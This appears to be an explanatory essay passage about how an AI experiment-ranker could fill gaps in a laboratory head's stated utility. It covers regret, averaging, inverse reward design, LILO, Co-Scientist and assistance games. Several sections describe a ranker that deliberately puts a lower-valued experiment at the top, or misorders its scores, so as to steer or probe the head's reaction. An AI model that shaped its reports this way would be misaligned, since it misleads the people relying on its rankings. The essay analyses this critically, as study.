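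Some philosophers deny that preferences are ever incomplete. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that preferring tea to coffee is the same as liking tea more than coffee. By the logic of comparisons, they say, a person who has any preferences about two things must like one more or like both equally. They defend the general principle behind this claim in *The case for comparability*. On their view, a person who can't choose between the two experiments has a preference or is indifferent, but doesn't know which. They accept that almost everyone disagrees with them, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to some of their arguments. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, it doesn't help the laboratory much, because people can't report a preference they can't detect. A ranker would have to infer the preference from other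 evidence and couldn't check the result by asking its owner.

John Broome and others think such comparisons are vague, in the way that it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. More data about the experiments wouldn't settle the head's comparison, just as counting the man's hairs wouldn't settle whether he is bald, so someone would still have to decide where to draw the line.

A more practical reply to Spizzirri is that people can form a view when asked. Wang agrees that people without a preference can form one by deliberating, without learning new facts, and argues that current AI agents cannot do the equivalent because they can't revise their own objectives as people do. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people create some of their reasons by an act of will. The head of the laboratory might think about the animals over a weekend and come back with a weight of 0.1. The study's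 net value would then be 11.4, and the assay would rank first because of a view the head actually holds.

This shows that the ranker can get a usable weight, but not that the head already held it. If the head only decided over the weekend, a ranker that guessed 0.1 on Friday was lucky. The guess could be defended as a correct prediction of what the head would say, which is fair if they would give roughly the same answer however the question came up. But they might say 0.02 after meeting patients and 0.2 after visiting the animal house. Each prediction would then be accurate for its own circumstances, and nothing the head thought on Friday would favour one over the other.

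### What can be estimated and what someone must decide

A ranker can estimate an undisclosed weight by using past decisions to narrow the range and asking the head of the laboratory whether a guess is wrong. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty also makes sense. If the weight is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.12, the average is 0.085, which gives the study an expected net value of 12.0 and puts the assay ahead by 0.2.

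If the preference is unsettled and both weights are merely permissible, the two halves in the same sum are no longer probabilities, because there is no true weight to be uncertain about. Averaging is then a decision to compromise between the weights, and it happens to choose the assay. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) proposes that AI systems use uncertain objectives and gives two ways to represent them. A probability distribution over complete rankings suits an undisclosed preference, while a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, better suits an unsettled one.

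Someone has to decide an unsettled weight, and a computer can prepare that decision without making it. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States whose researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies. They could rule out any policy that another one matched or beat on every measure. Among the remaining policies, greater fairness between regions had drawbacks, such as more deaths, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers. King similarly says that AI scientists can estimate how much answering a question would reduce uncertainty but cannot determine on their own which human needs should come first.

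Whoever decides also needs to keep to the decision. If neither experiment is better, swapping one for the other always looks acceptable, even at a slightly higher price. The laboratory could cancel the animal study for a slightly overpriced assay, then cancel the assay for a slightly overpriced study, and so pay more for the experiment it had originally booked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who keeps changing careers. Broome answers that choosing the assay over the study also means choosing it over any worse version of the study, so the second swap would go back on the first choice unless the laboratory's head had changed their mind. A ranker that picked a new weight from the permissible range each time it ran could lead the laboratory to make both swaps.

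## Choosing how to fill a gap

The threshold weight of 0.08 shows that the animals could change the ranking, but the ranker still needs a weight, or some way to manage without one. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities to two. Either the head of the laboratory gives animals no weight at all, or they count each animal as 0.2 points, and the two are equally likely. At 0.2 points each, the study's 40 animals cost 8 points. With w as the weight per animal, the net values are:

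| | w = 0 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal study | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Cell assay | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The ranker could handle the gap in several ways, from taking the stated utility literally, which leaves the machine nothing to judge, to having a language model pick the weight.

### Reading the utility literally

The head of the laboratory mentioned no penalty for animals, so a literal ranker uses w = 0 and puts the animal study first, 15.4 to 12.2. Anyone who has the stated utility can reproduce this ranking without guessing what value the ranker used for w. If the result is bad, the head knows to correct the stated utility.

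The zero weight has an even chance of being wrong, though. If the true weight is 0.2, the laboratory ends up 4.8 points worse off than if it had run the assay, and the ranking does not show this risk.

Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose the ranker compares 50 animal studies of different sizes. More animals generally make a result more reliable, and the stated utility includes only their purchase price and upkeep as costs, so the largest studies tend to rise to the top. One way to catch this failure may be to check whether the top-ranked experiments are extreme in some respect that the stated utility leaves out.

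### Reporting the threshold

A ranker can also decline to pick a weight and instead report that the animal study comes first if an animal counts for less than 0.08 points, and the cell assay otherwise. It can still rule out running neither experiment, because that option ranks last at both weights.

This leaves the judgement with the head of the laboratory, and it suits an unsettled preference particularly well. Its main drawback is that the number of cases can double with each unrelated gap, so ten gaps could produce 1,024. The head may also find it no easier to say whether an animal is worth 0.08 points than to supply a weight. And if software starts the next experiment automatically, it needs a single answer.

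A conditional report fails when people stop reading the condition. The laboratory could test for this by swapping the order in which the report lists the two experiments. If people run whichever one appears first, they are letting the page layout determine how the gap is filled.

### Asking the principal

The ranker can calculate in advance how much an answer from the head would be worth, using the same value-of-information formula as for an experiment. With w known, it would recommend the study when w is 0 and the assay when w is 0.2, for an average of 0.5 × 15.4 + 0.5 × 12.2 = 13.8 points. Without asking, its best choice is the assay, which is worth 12.2 points either way. The answer is therefore worth 1.6 points, and the ranker should ask if the time and delay would lose fewer points than that.

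The same calculation shows which questions to skip. If the two possible weights were 0 and 0.05, the study would rank first with either, so the answer would have no value.

Asking is worth less when the answer might be wrong. Suppose the head's reply matches their real view 80% of the time. A reply of "zero" then leaves a 20% chance that w is 0.2, so the study is worth 13.8 points on average. After a reply of "0.2", the assay is still better, at 12.2. The average over both replies is 13.0, so asking is worth 0.8 points, half as much as before. If replies are right less than 60% of the time, no reply should change the recommendation.

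Asking gives more direct evidence of what the principal wants than any of the other procedures. In assistance games, formal models in which a machine serves a person whose aims only that person knows, asking can be part of the machine's best strategy. But if the head has no settled view, they may invent one to be helpful. The ranker could check by asking both how many animals they would accept in exchange for a more reliable result and how much reliability they would give up to spare 40 animals. If the two answers fall on opposite sides of 0.08, the preference is probably unsettled. Asking also can't help with a term that neither the ranker nor the head has thought of.

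### Minimizing the greatest regret

If the head is unavailable, or has thought about it and still can't say, the ranker can choose the experiment whose worst possible mistake is smallest. An option's *regret* at a given weight is how far its net value falls below that of the best option at that weight. The study is best if w is 0, where the assay's regret is 3.2 points, and the assay is best if w is 0.2, where the study's regret is 4.8 points. The assay's greatest regret is smaller, so it ranks first.

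This procedure needs a range of possible weights but no probabilities, so it also works when a preference is unsettled. It tends to favour compromises. For example, running the assay first, and the study only after a positive result, isn't the best plan at either weight, but its maximum regret is 3.4 points, almost as low as the assay's.

Comparing the options' worst scores instead of their regret is unreliable, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains. Worst-case scores depend on where the scale starts, which is usually arbitrary. In the laboratory, the ranker could subtract points for each animal used or add points for each of the 40 animals spared. With subtraction, the study's worst score is 7.4 and the assay's is 12.2, so the assay wins. With addition, the study scores 15.4 at either weight and the assay's worst score is 12.2, so the study wins,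 even though the experiments and the head's values haven't changed. Regret doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the differences between options, which are the same under both conventions.

Regret depends heavily on the ends of the range, so whoever decides which weights are possible can decide the ranking. If the larger weight were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the study's greatest regret would fall to 2.8 points and the study would rank first.

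The ranking also depends on which experiments are on the list. Suppose someone adds a larger study with 80 animals and a net value of 17.6 points before counting the animals. At w = 0.2 it is worth only 1.6 points, so its greatest regret is 10.6 and it ranks last of the three. But its high value at w = 0 raises the assay's regret at that weight to 5.4, above the original study's 4.8, so the original study moves into first place. Adding an experiment that the laboratory would never choose has reversed the order of the other two. Adding and removing weak candidates is a good way to test a ranking for this problem.

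### Checking every plausible reading of a rule

Some gaps are in rules. The head might tell the ranker to avoid unnecessary harm to animals without explaining "unnecessary". Scientist AI's guardrail would check a proposed action against every plausible reading, in three steps:

1. Generate the plausible interpretations of the rule, with a probability for each.
2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
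3. Block the action if that probability is above a set limit.

Suppose "unnecessary" has two plausible readings. A strict one forbids using animals whenever a cell test could help answer the question, and the study has a 30% chance of violating it. A looser one forbids only untreated pain, and the study has a 5% chance of violating it. The chance that the study violates at least one reading is then at least 30%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would block it.

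Averaging the readings might let it through. If the strict reading has a 10% chance of being the intended one, the averaged probability of a violation is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075, which is below the limit. The guardrail protects people in case an unlikely reading with serious consequences turns out to be right. The design also calls for a stricter limit when the system is unsure of its estimates, and it lets the guardrail refer cases to humans.

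A veto can't make trade-offs, however, so the guardrail would block the study no matter how much the laboratory could learn from it. The guardrail also becomes stricter as the number of readings grows. With 20 independent readings, each with a 1% chance of violation, the probability of violating at least one is about 18%, so an interpreter that produces enough readings could cause almost everything to be blocked. If routine experiments start to fail the check, the list of readings is probably too long. A list that is too short is harder to notice, because the guardrail approves an action that it should have stopped.

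### Averaging over the possible weights

Expected utility theory treats uncertainty about the weight like any other uncertainty. The study's average net value is 0.5 × 15.4 + 0.5 × 7.4 = 11.4, so the assay ranks first with 12.2.

Averaging, unlike minimizing the greatest regret, takes account of how likely each weight is. If there were only a 1% chance that w was 0.2, minimizing the greatest regret would still put the assay first. Averaging would put the study first, with an average of 15.3, and that ranking seems more sensible. With these two weights, the study leads on average whenever the chance of the larger weight is below 40%.

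Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing the average is equivalent to using the average weight. Here that weight is 0.1, which again gives 15.4 − 40 × 0.1 = 11.4. A ranker that averages therefore produces the same list as one whose principal definitely holds a weight of 0.1, even though nobody in the example thinks 0.1 is right. Printing the range from 7.4 to 15.4 beside the average would at least show the head that the order depends on a guess.

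The method works well only if its probabilities are accurate. If the ranker assigns a 50% probability to the larger weight in many different laboratories, about half of their heads should hold that weight. If nearly all of them do, the probabilities were wrong. This test requires the heads to have weights, so it can't be used when a preference is unsettled.

### Treating the stated utility as evidence

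The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and one source is the stated utility itself. People write a utility function with particular situations in mind and try to make sure it leads to good choices there. What they wrote is strong evidence of what they want in those situations, and may be no evidence at all about others. *Inverse reward design*, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, turns this idea into a formula. In plainer notation, it is:

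```
P(w | stated, setting)  ∝  P(w) × exp( β × V(w) ) / Z(w)
```

The left side is the probability that w is the true weight, given the stated utility and the setting for which the person wrote it. P(w) is the probability before reading the stated utility. V(w) is how good the results would be, judged by w, if a machine followed the stated utility in that setting. The number β measures how good people are at writing utilities that lead to good results. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every utility the person could have written, so that a weight doesn't become more probable just because it makes every possible utility look good.

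Suppose the head had only *in vitro* experiments in mind when they wrote the utility, meaning experiments on cells or tissue outside a living body. None of those experiments used animals, so the results would have been equally good whether w was 0 or 0.2, and whether or not the head mentioned animals. V(w) and Z(w) are then the same for both weights, so the head's silence about animals is no evidence about w, and the probabilities stay at 50% each.

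Now suppose the head wrote the utility with both the assay and the animal study in view. For simplicity, assume they could either write nothing about animals, which leads to the study, or write a penalty of 0.2 points per animal, which leads to the assay. For a head whose true weight is 0, silence yields 15.4 points and the penalty yields 12.2. For a head whose true weight is 0.2, silence yields 7.4 and the penalty 12.2. If β is 0.5, the first head would stay silent about 83% of the time and the second only about 8%. The silence therefore lowers the probability that w is 0.2 from 50% to about 9%. This raises the study's average net value to 14.7, so it ranks above the assay at 12.2.

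So the same words can justify opposite rankings, depending on what the head was thinking about when they wrote them. The ranking also depends on β. If β is below about 0.1, people are so careless that their silence is weak evidence, and the assay still ranks higher.

#### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. An imaginary engineer wants the robot to get there quickly, keep off the grass and stay out of lava. She writes its reward function for a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but the robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava. One robot followed the written reward literally. Others used inverse reward design to sample reward functions that would have worked about as well on the training map, then planned for the worst of them. The researchers measured how often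 each robot entered the lava.

In one version of the task, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and the lava indicator had a meaningless weight. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed during training, but one of them read lava as the target. The literal robot could drive straight into the lava in both versions, while the others reliably avoided this mistake. Two harder versions gave the robot only a list of 50 measurements for each square, with no indicator for lava. Inverse reward design still helped when the engineer had based the reward directly on the measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as target.

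The robots avoided the lava because they planned for the worst case. Inference told them only that the training map contained no information about lava. If the possible weights on lava had averaged out to zero, a robot that planned using the average would have had no reason to go around it.

This caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Similarly, a ranker built this way might reject the test on laboratory-grown human tissue just because it was new, even though that test had the highest net value, 18.6. The method also needs a roughly correct utility among the candidates it considers, so a ranker whose candidates have no term for animals can't infer a weight for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, which again means asking the principal.

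#### When the setting is unknown

The robot in Lavaland knew the training map, but a ranker may not know which experiments the head had in mind. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, studied this problem with a simulated expert who advises a mushroom forager. The expert may be thinking only about the mushrooms in front of them, or about many patches the forager will visit later. The forager uses the advice to infer the value of features the expert didn't mention, such as spots or colour.

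When the forager knew how far ahead the expert was thinking, these inferences led to better choices than taking the advice literally. But when the expert was thinking only about the current patch and the forager assumed the expert was thinking further ahead, the forager generalized too much and did worse than one who took the advice literally. A forager who was unsure how far ahead the expert was thinking drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that loss. Sumers and colleagues ran only simulations, so their results do not show whether real speakers choose their words this way.

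The laboratory's ranker can do the same. Suppose there is an even chance that the head had the animal study in mind. If they didn't, the model treats silence and a penalty as equally likely at either weight. Combining the two cases gives a probability of about 30% that w is 0.2, and an average net value of 13.0 for the study. The study still ranks first, but by only 0.8 points. A dated note of which experiments were under discussion would settle whether the head had the study in mind, with much less effort than any inference.

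### Letting a language model supply the weight

The last procedure is to describe the laboratory and its experiments to a language model and ask it for a weight. If it answers 0.1, the study's net value is 11.4 and the assay ranks first. An answer of 0.05 raises the study's net value to 13.4, which puts the study first.

A language model can draw on far more context than the other procedures, including the laboratory's past decisions, its ethics policy and the customs of the field. It can also notice the animals unprompted, whereas the other procedures start only after somebody has found a gap. But its answer looks just as definite as a weight the head supplied, and it may be closer to what people in the training data tended to write than to what this head wants.

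The laboratory could easily check for some failures. It could reword the description and see whether the answer crosses 0.08. It could also describe two laboratory heads with opposite records on animal studies. If the model fills in the same weight for both, the weight doesn't reflect either head's record.

### Using a language model to interpret feedback

A more careful design confines the language model to interpreting what the principal has said. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing expensive experiments a batch at a time. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks experiments that look promising or whose results are still uncertain. It normally needs a score for each result, but LILO works from a decision-maker's written comments instead.

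A run begins with general questions about the decision-maker's goals. Each round then has three steps:

1. The statistical model picks a batch of experiments, and someone runs them. In the first round the batch is random.
2. The language model writes questions about the results, and the decision-maker answers in their own words.
3. The language model goes through pairs of results and labels the one that the decision-maker would prefer, judging by everything they have said. The statistical model turns these labels into an estimate of how much the decision-maker would like each possible experiment's result, and of how uncertain that estimate is.

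The head of the laboratory might write that they would rather not use mice unless the cell work is inconclusive. That sentence is enough to label many pairs of results, even though it doesn't contain a weight.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten simulated problems, including car safety and indoor temperature, running each problem 32 times for eight rounds. The decision-maker answered two questions per round. They compared LILO with four other methods. Two also used written answers, but had the language model choose the next experiments. The other two used Bayesian optimization without language. One was given the better result in each of two pairs per round, and the other received the exact utility of two results per round, which no real person could provide.

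LILO generally did best, especially in the early rounds. The versions that let the language model choose the experiments sometimes started well but hardly improved. On one problem, where utility ran from 0 to 1, LILO reached 0.69 by the eighth round, while the method using comparisons reached 0.50 and the method using exact utilities reached 0.54. On two related problems, LILO and the exact-utility method both finished at 0.76 and 0.86, and the comparison method finished at 0.74 and 0.83. One written answer per round could help as much as 8 to 16 comparisons. In runs of 16 rounds, the methods that used comparisons or exact utilities caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

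The language model's labels agreed with the true utility about 85% of the time in the first round and more than 90% later. Labelling pairs also worked better than having the model score each result. A ranker might therefore learn more by asking a language model which of two results the head would prefer than by asking it for a value of w.

In these tests, a second language model played the decision-maker in place of a person, using a description of the true utility function and a table of scores. On the problem where LILO had its large lead, the decision-maker's first message gave the exact ideal outcome. The two methods without language never received this information, which probably explains part of the lead, though real people sometimes know their targets too.

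A bigger limitation is that every simulated decision-maker had a complete utility function, so the tests couldn't show how LILO would treat someone who has never made up their mind about animals. LILO always labels one result as better, so it would give that person a preference they don't have. The statistical model allows for random labelling errors, but it wouldn't correct a consistent one, such as always overestimating how much people care about animals.

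### Default criteria in a working research system

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns ranked hypotheses with proposed experiments. Co-Scientist has five default criteria:

- alignment with the scientist's goal, preferences and constraints
- plausibility
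- novelty
- testability
- safety, which also covers unethical research

Scientists can add their own criteria, and Co-Scientist derives others from the request. In one example, a scientist asked for a novel hypothesis about a cause of the nerve disease ALS, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment to test it. Co-Scientist turned this into a preference for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism, two attributes to judge by (novelty and feasibility), and two constraints, that the hypothesis should be correct and novel. The scientist hadn't explicitly asked for a correct hypothesis, so the system filled a gap by requiring one, which hardly anyone would object to. But neither the scientist nor the system specified how much feasibility to give up for more novelty.

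The ranking settles that trade-off implicitly. Co-Scientist runs a tournament in which a language model compares two hypotheses at a time, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts, and picks a winner. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200, which rises or falls with its wins and losses, as in chess. The debate instructions mention correctness, usefulness, detail, novelty and "desirability for implementation" but give no weights, so there is no written weight for which anyone could calculate a threshold. A scientist who wants to know why one hypothesis beat another has to read the system's recorded reasoning.

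The order in which the model receives two hypotheses can also affect which one it ranks higher. Gottweis and colleagues found that simulated debates reduced this bias. Running each comparison in both orders would be a simple check for it elsewhere.

Co-Scientist treats safety differently from the other criteria. Before the tournament, it removes hypotheses that look unsafe, and the user never sees them. If it rejected a study because of the animals, the head of the laboratory couldn't tell from the ranking that the study had been an option, although the system logs its decisions for later auditing.

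Cancer specialists supplied further criteria when Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. They reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates, favouring drugs that act on several disease processes at once, and picked five for laboratory tests. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. This is encouraging evidence for the system and the specialists together, but it doesn't show that the default criteria alone would have picked the same drugs.

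In *Mechanist* (2026), a language model uses similar criteria of novelty, impact and testability to score hypotheses about how AI systems work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also includes prompts for judging novelty, feasibility and probability, and defines a feasible hypothesis as one that researchers can measure, implement and test. An animal study could score full marks on all of these criteria. A ranker that also applied King's test of whether researchers can obtain the evidence ethically would have to consider the animals, though it would still need a weight for them.

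### Combining the procedures

A ranker can combine procedures, and language models may be more useful for finding gaps than for filling them. The ranker could have a language model list everything about the experiments that the stated utility leaves out. It could then calculate a threshold for each item, discard those that can't plausibly change the order, and ask the head about the rest, as long as each answer is worth the trouble of asking. If the head has a view but can't be reached, the ranker could average over the likely weights. If the head has thought about it and has no view, the ranker could report the threshold, or minimize regret if the laboratory needs a single answer.

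In the laboratory, the language model would only have to detect that one experiment uses 40 animals, and the head would supply the weight. The model might also detect a drawback that the experiment's name doesn't reveal, such as the dangerous solvent.

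## Deciding whether gap-filling is value learning or an assistance game

Suppose the ranker asks about the animals, and the head of the laboratory replies that each one counts for 0.2 points. A program can use this reply in three ways. It can store the reply as a fact about the head, alongside its facts about the compound, and use it to predict what the head will say or do. It can estimate the head's utility function from the reply and pass the estimate to a separate planner that looks for the best option. Or it can learn and plan with a single policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that accounts for what it may later find out about the head.

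All three start with value learning but differ in what the program does next. A ranker that only predicts is much closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool than one that plans around the head's future replies.

### Reward learning and assistance

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of planning, and Shah later explained the comparison on the TalkRL podcast. In *reward learning*, one module interacts with a person and estimates what they want, and it can pass on its uncertainty along with the estimate. A second module then acts to get the best expected result, but it can't go back and ask the person anything. In *assistance*, the program assumes that the person's behaviour depends on a reward function the program cannot see. It learns about that function only because doing so will help it act better.

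Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A reward-learning robot can't make this plan, because asking a question isn't one of the actions its planner can choose. In the laboratory, an assistance program might suggest preparing a batch of the compound, which both experiments need, while the head thinks about the animals.

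The two designs also lead to different questions. A robot built only to estimate Alice's reward function might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. Her answers would reveal something about her preferences, but probably nothing the robot will need. In the laboratory, it might ask whether an animal counts for 0 or 0.05 points. The answer could provide a full bit of information about the head without changing the ranking.

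An assistance program can also learn and help during the same task. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Alternating between the two modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't achieve this, because neither module plans around what the other will do.

Reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. A ranker fits this description if it settles on a value for w, the weight per animal, then prints one list and gets no further input from the head. For a single ranking with no follow-up, the choice between the two designs makes little practical difference.

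### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition of an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

```
S          the possible states of the world
A_H, A_R   the actions available to the human and to the robot
T          the probability of each next state, given the current state
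           and both players' actions
Θ          the possible reward parameters; the true one is θ
R          the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
P0         the prior probability of each starting state and θ
γ          a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards
```

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P0. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, although both know the prior. In each round, both players see the state and act, and each sees the other's action. Both receive the same reward R, so the robot does well only if the human does. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so when it raises the shared reward.

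Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember everything that has happened. If w can only be 0 or 0.2, the robot's beliefs amount to a single number, the probability that w is 0.2.

They also prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if θ equaled its average under the robot's beliefs. The same averaging led the ranker to use a weight of 0.1 and put the assay first.

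Their example with office supplies shows why it matters that the human is a player too. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. But the robot would infer that they strongly prefer staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If the human makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1 point, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

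The head of the laboratory may similarly turn down a study with only two animals to show that they care about animals, even though they would have run it if nobody had been learning from their choice. A ranker that treats every choice as the best one for the experiment at hand would then overestimate w. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots did better when the demonstrator chose a route that taught them about the rewards than when the demonstrator chose the most rewarding route.

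### Fitting the ranker into the game

The laboratory's situation can supply all the main parts of the game:

| Part of the game | In the laboratory |
|---|---|
| State | What is known about the compound, and which experiments the laboratory has run |
| Human's actions | Writing the stated utility, answering questions, choosing and running experiments |
| Robot's actions | Printing a ranking, a threshold or a question |
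| Reward parameter θ | The weight w, either 0 or 0.2 |
| Shared reward | The net value of whatever the laboratory runs, minus the cost of answering questions |
| Prior | A probability of 50% for each weight |

The ranker's action is the report, because the head chooses the experiment. The ranker observes the stated utility, the head's replies and choices, and the experimental results, but not w.

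The table alone doesn't make the ranker a player, because it would fit a ranker that reads the stated utility literally, or even a printed price list on the laboratory wall, just as well. Whether the ranker is a player depends on whether anything selects its reports because they raise the shared reward. A ranker that scores each experiment and sorts the scores doesn't meet this condition, because it looks for the experiment with the highest net value without comparing possible reports by what would happen after the head reads them.

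Usually nobody could tell the difference from the output. A sorting program that averages over the two weights lists the assay first, by 12.2 points to 11.4. A program that chooses its report for the effect it will have will also list the assay first if it predicts that the head will run whichever experiment is at the top.

Suppose the head distrusts top recommendations and always runs the second experiment on the list, and both programs have this information. The sorting program still prints the assay first, so the laboratory runs the study. The player prints the study first so that the laboratory runs the assay. A developer could test for this difference by changing only the description of how the head reads reports and checking whether the order changes.

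The test has to be about the head's response to the report, because even a sorting program must predict how people will respond to an experiment's result.

Training can also turn a sorting program into something closer to a player in an assistance game. Suppose developers test many versions of the ranker and keep the ones whose laboratories report the best outcomes. The code may still appear only to score and sort experiments, but the developers have selected its reports for their effects. If laboratories tend to run the second-ranked experiment, this process could favour a version whose slightly wrong scores put the best experiment second.

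On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how people train a system from what the trained system does. Developers can use human feedback to train a program that works like either a value learner or a player in an assistance game. So the fact that a ranker learned from people's comments doesn't show whether it is a player.

### Where each way of filling a gap belongs

Most of the procedures for filling a gap don't put the ranker in an assistance game, and several involve no value learning either:

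| Procedure | Is it value learning? | Is the ranker a player? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the utility literally | No | No |
| Reporting the threshold | No | No |
| Minimizing the greatest regret | Only if evidence about the head supplied the range | No |
| Averaging over weights | Only if evidence about the head supplied the probabilities | No |
| Checking every plausible reading | Only if evidence about the speaker supplied the readings | No |
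| Inferring w from the stated utility | Yes | No |
| Taking a weight from a language model | Only if the answer depends on evidence about this head | No |
| Asking about every gap, by a fixed rule | Yes, once the head replies | No |
| Asking when the answer is worth the trouble | Yes, once the head replies | Yes |

Reporting a threshold isn't value learning because the 0.08 comes from the experiments' net values and the number of animals, and would be the same for any head with the same stated utility. Averaging and regret are methods for choosing under uncertainty, and they work the same way whether the uncertainty reflects careful research into the head's opinions or a programmer's guess.

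Value learning doesn't require anyone to answer a question either. On TalkRL, Shah imagined an AI system that arrives on Earth knowing physics but nothing about people. If it sees fragile vases still standing, it can infer that people want them intact, because otherwise some would probably have been knocked over by now. A ranker might similarly notice that the laboratory has maintained an expensive collection of human cell lines and infer that somebody there wants to avoid using animals. This kind of evidence is easy to gather but also easy to misread. Shah accepts that a robot judging by how the world distributes food would conclude that rich countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. That may describe their behavior accurately, but it isn't necessarily what anyone wants a machine to learn. The ranker could also be wrong about the laboratory, which may have the cell lines only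 because they came with a grant.

In the last row of the table, asking a question makes the ranker a player in an assistance game, though a very small and apparently harmless one. The ranker calculated that a reliable answer was worth 1.6 points and asked because that outweighed the time the question would take, so it selected the question for its effect on what the laboratory would later run. The designers can avoid this by putting the question on the list as another item, "decide how much the animals count: worth 1.6 points, before subtracting for your time". The head can then decide whether to answer, just as they decide whether to run the assay, whereas a program that interrupts them because it expects the answer to be worth their time has made that decision itself.

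### An experiment proposed for the reaction it will get

A ranker could also learn w without asking, by proposing an experiment and seeing how the head reacts. Suppose the two weights are still equally likely. If the ranker puts the assay first, the head runs it without much thought, and the laboratory gets 12.2 points. If the ranker puts the animal study first, a head whose weight is 0 runs it, for 15.4 points, while a head whose weight is 0.2 objects and runs the assay instead, for 12.2. The average is 13.8, so a player would put the study first, even though it estimates the study's net value at only 11.4.

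People often make suggestions to find out what someone else wants. A junior researcher who is unsure how a supervisor feels about animal work might suggest a study just to see how the supervisor reacts. But unlike the researcher's suggestion, the ranker's list is presented as a ranking by expected value, and it now has the wrong experiment at the top.

The strategy also works less well when people are reluctant to object. If only half the heads who mind about the animals speak up, the average falls to 12.6 points. This is still more than 12.2, so the player would put the study first. But a quarter of all laboratories would run the study even though the assay would have been worth 4.8 points more to their head. The average falls below 12.2 only when fewer than one in three of the heads who mind object.

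An honest report could provide everything the player gains here. The ranker could list the assay first and note that the study would rank first if an animal counts for less than 0.08 points. A head who reads the note runs the study if their weight is 0 and the assay if it is 0.2. The average is again 13.8 points, and every score on the list is correct.

In a harder version, the experiment reveals the head's weight, w. Suppose the head runs whichever experiment is ranked first, and learns how they feel about the animals only after seeing the study. Next month the laboratory will face the same choice with another compound. Running the assay both times is worth 24.4 points on average. Running the study first is worth 11.4 points this month and 13.8 next month, when the head's view is known, for a total of 25.2. The study should therefore rank first by the ranker's own figures, because it provides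 information about w as well as about the compound.

This ranker isn't necessarily a player in an assistance game. The value-of-information formula counts anything the laboratory might learn from an experiment that would improve a later decision, not only facts about drugs. The ranking would also pass the earlier test, since the study would stay at the top even if the head always ran the second experiment. The benefit comes from running the experiment, which the head chooses to do, whereas in the first version it came from printing the list.

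The study comes first on both lists, so the head needs to see how the ranker reached that result. The report should separate the 11.4 points for this month's compound from the 1.6 points for learning about w. Otherwise the laboratory may use 40 animals partly to find out whether its head minds using animals, without the head realizing that this was a reason. Asking the head at the start would be better for the laboratory as long as it loses less than 2.4 points by doing so.

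Something like this already happens with LILO, the system that learns from written comments. It chooses experiments based partly on its uncertainty about how much the decision-maker will like the results, so some are useful because of the comments they will prompt.

### What it takes to solve an assistance game

Until recently, laboratories could not have built a full assistance player for a problem of realistic size. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In the game, which is based on Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks and the assistant helps without having seen the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

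A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to make four predictions from everything that has happened so far:

- which action the assistant should take
- how many points the pair will go on to earn
- which type of block belongs in each position in the finished house
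- what the person will do next

During training, the assistant uses these predictions to choose its moves by searching through possible sequences of actions. Predicting the goal is therefore separate from choosing an action, as in reward learning. But the search also anticipates what the person will do next, which makes this an assistance design. A program with separate components is therefore not necessarily just a reward learner.

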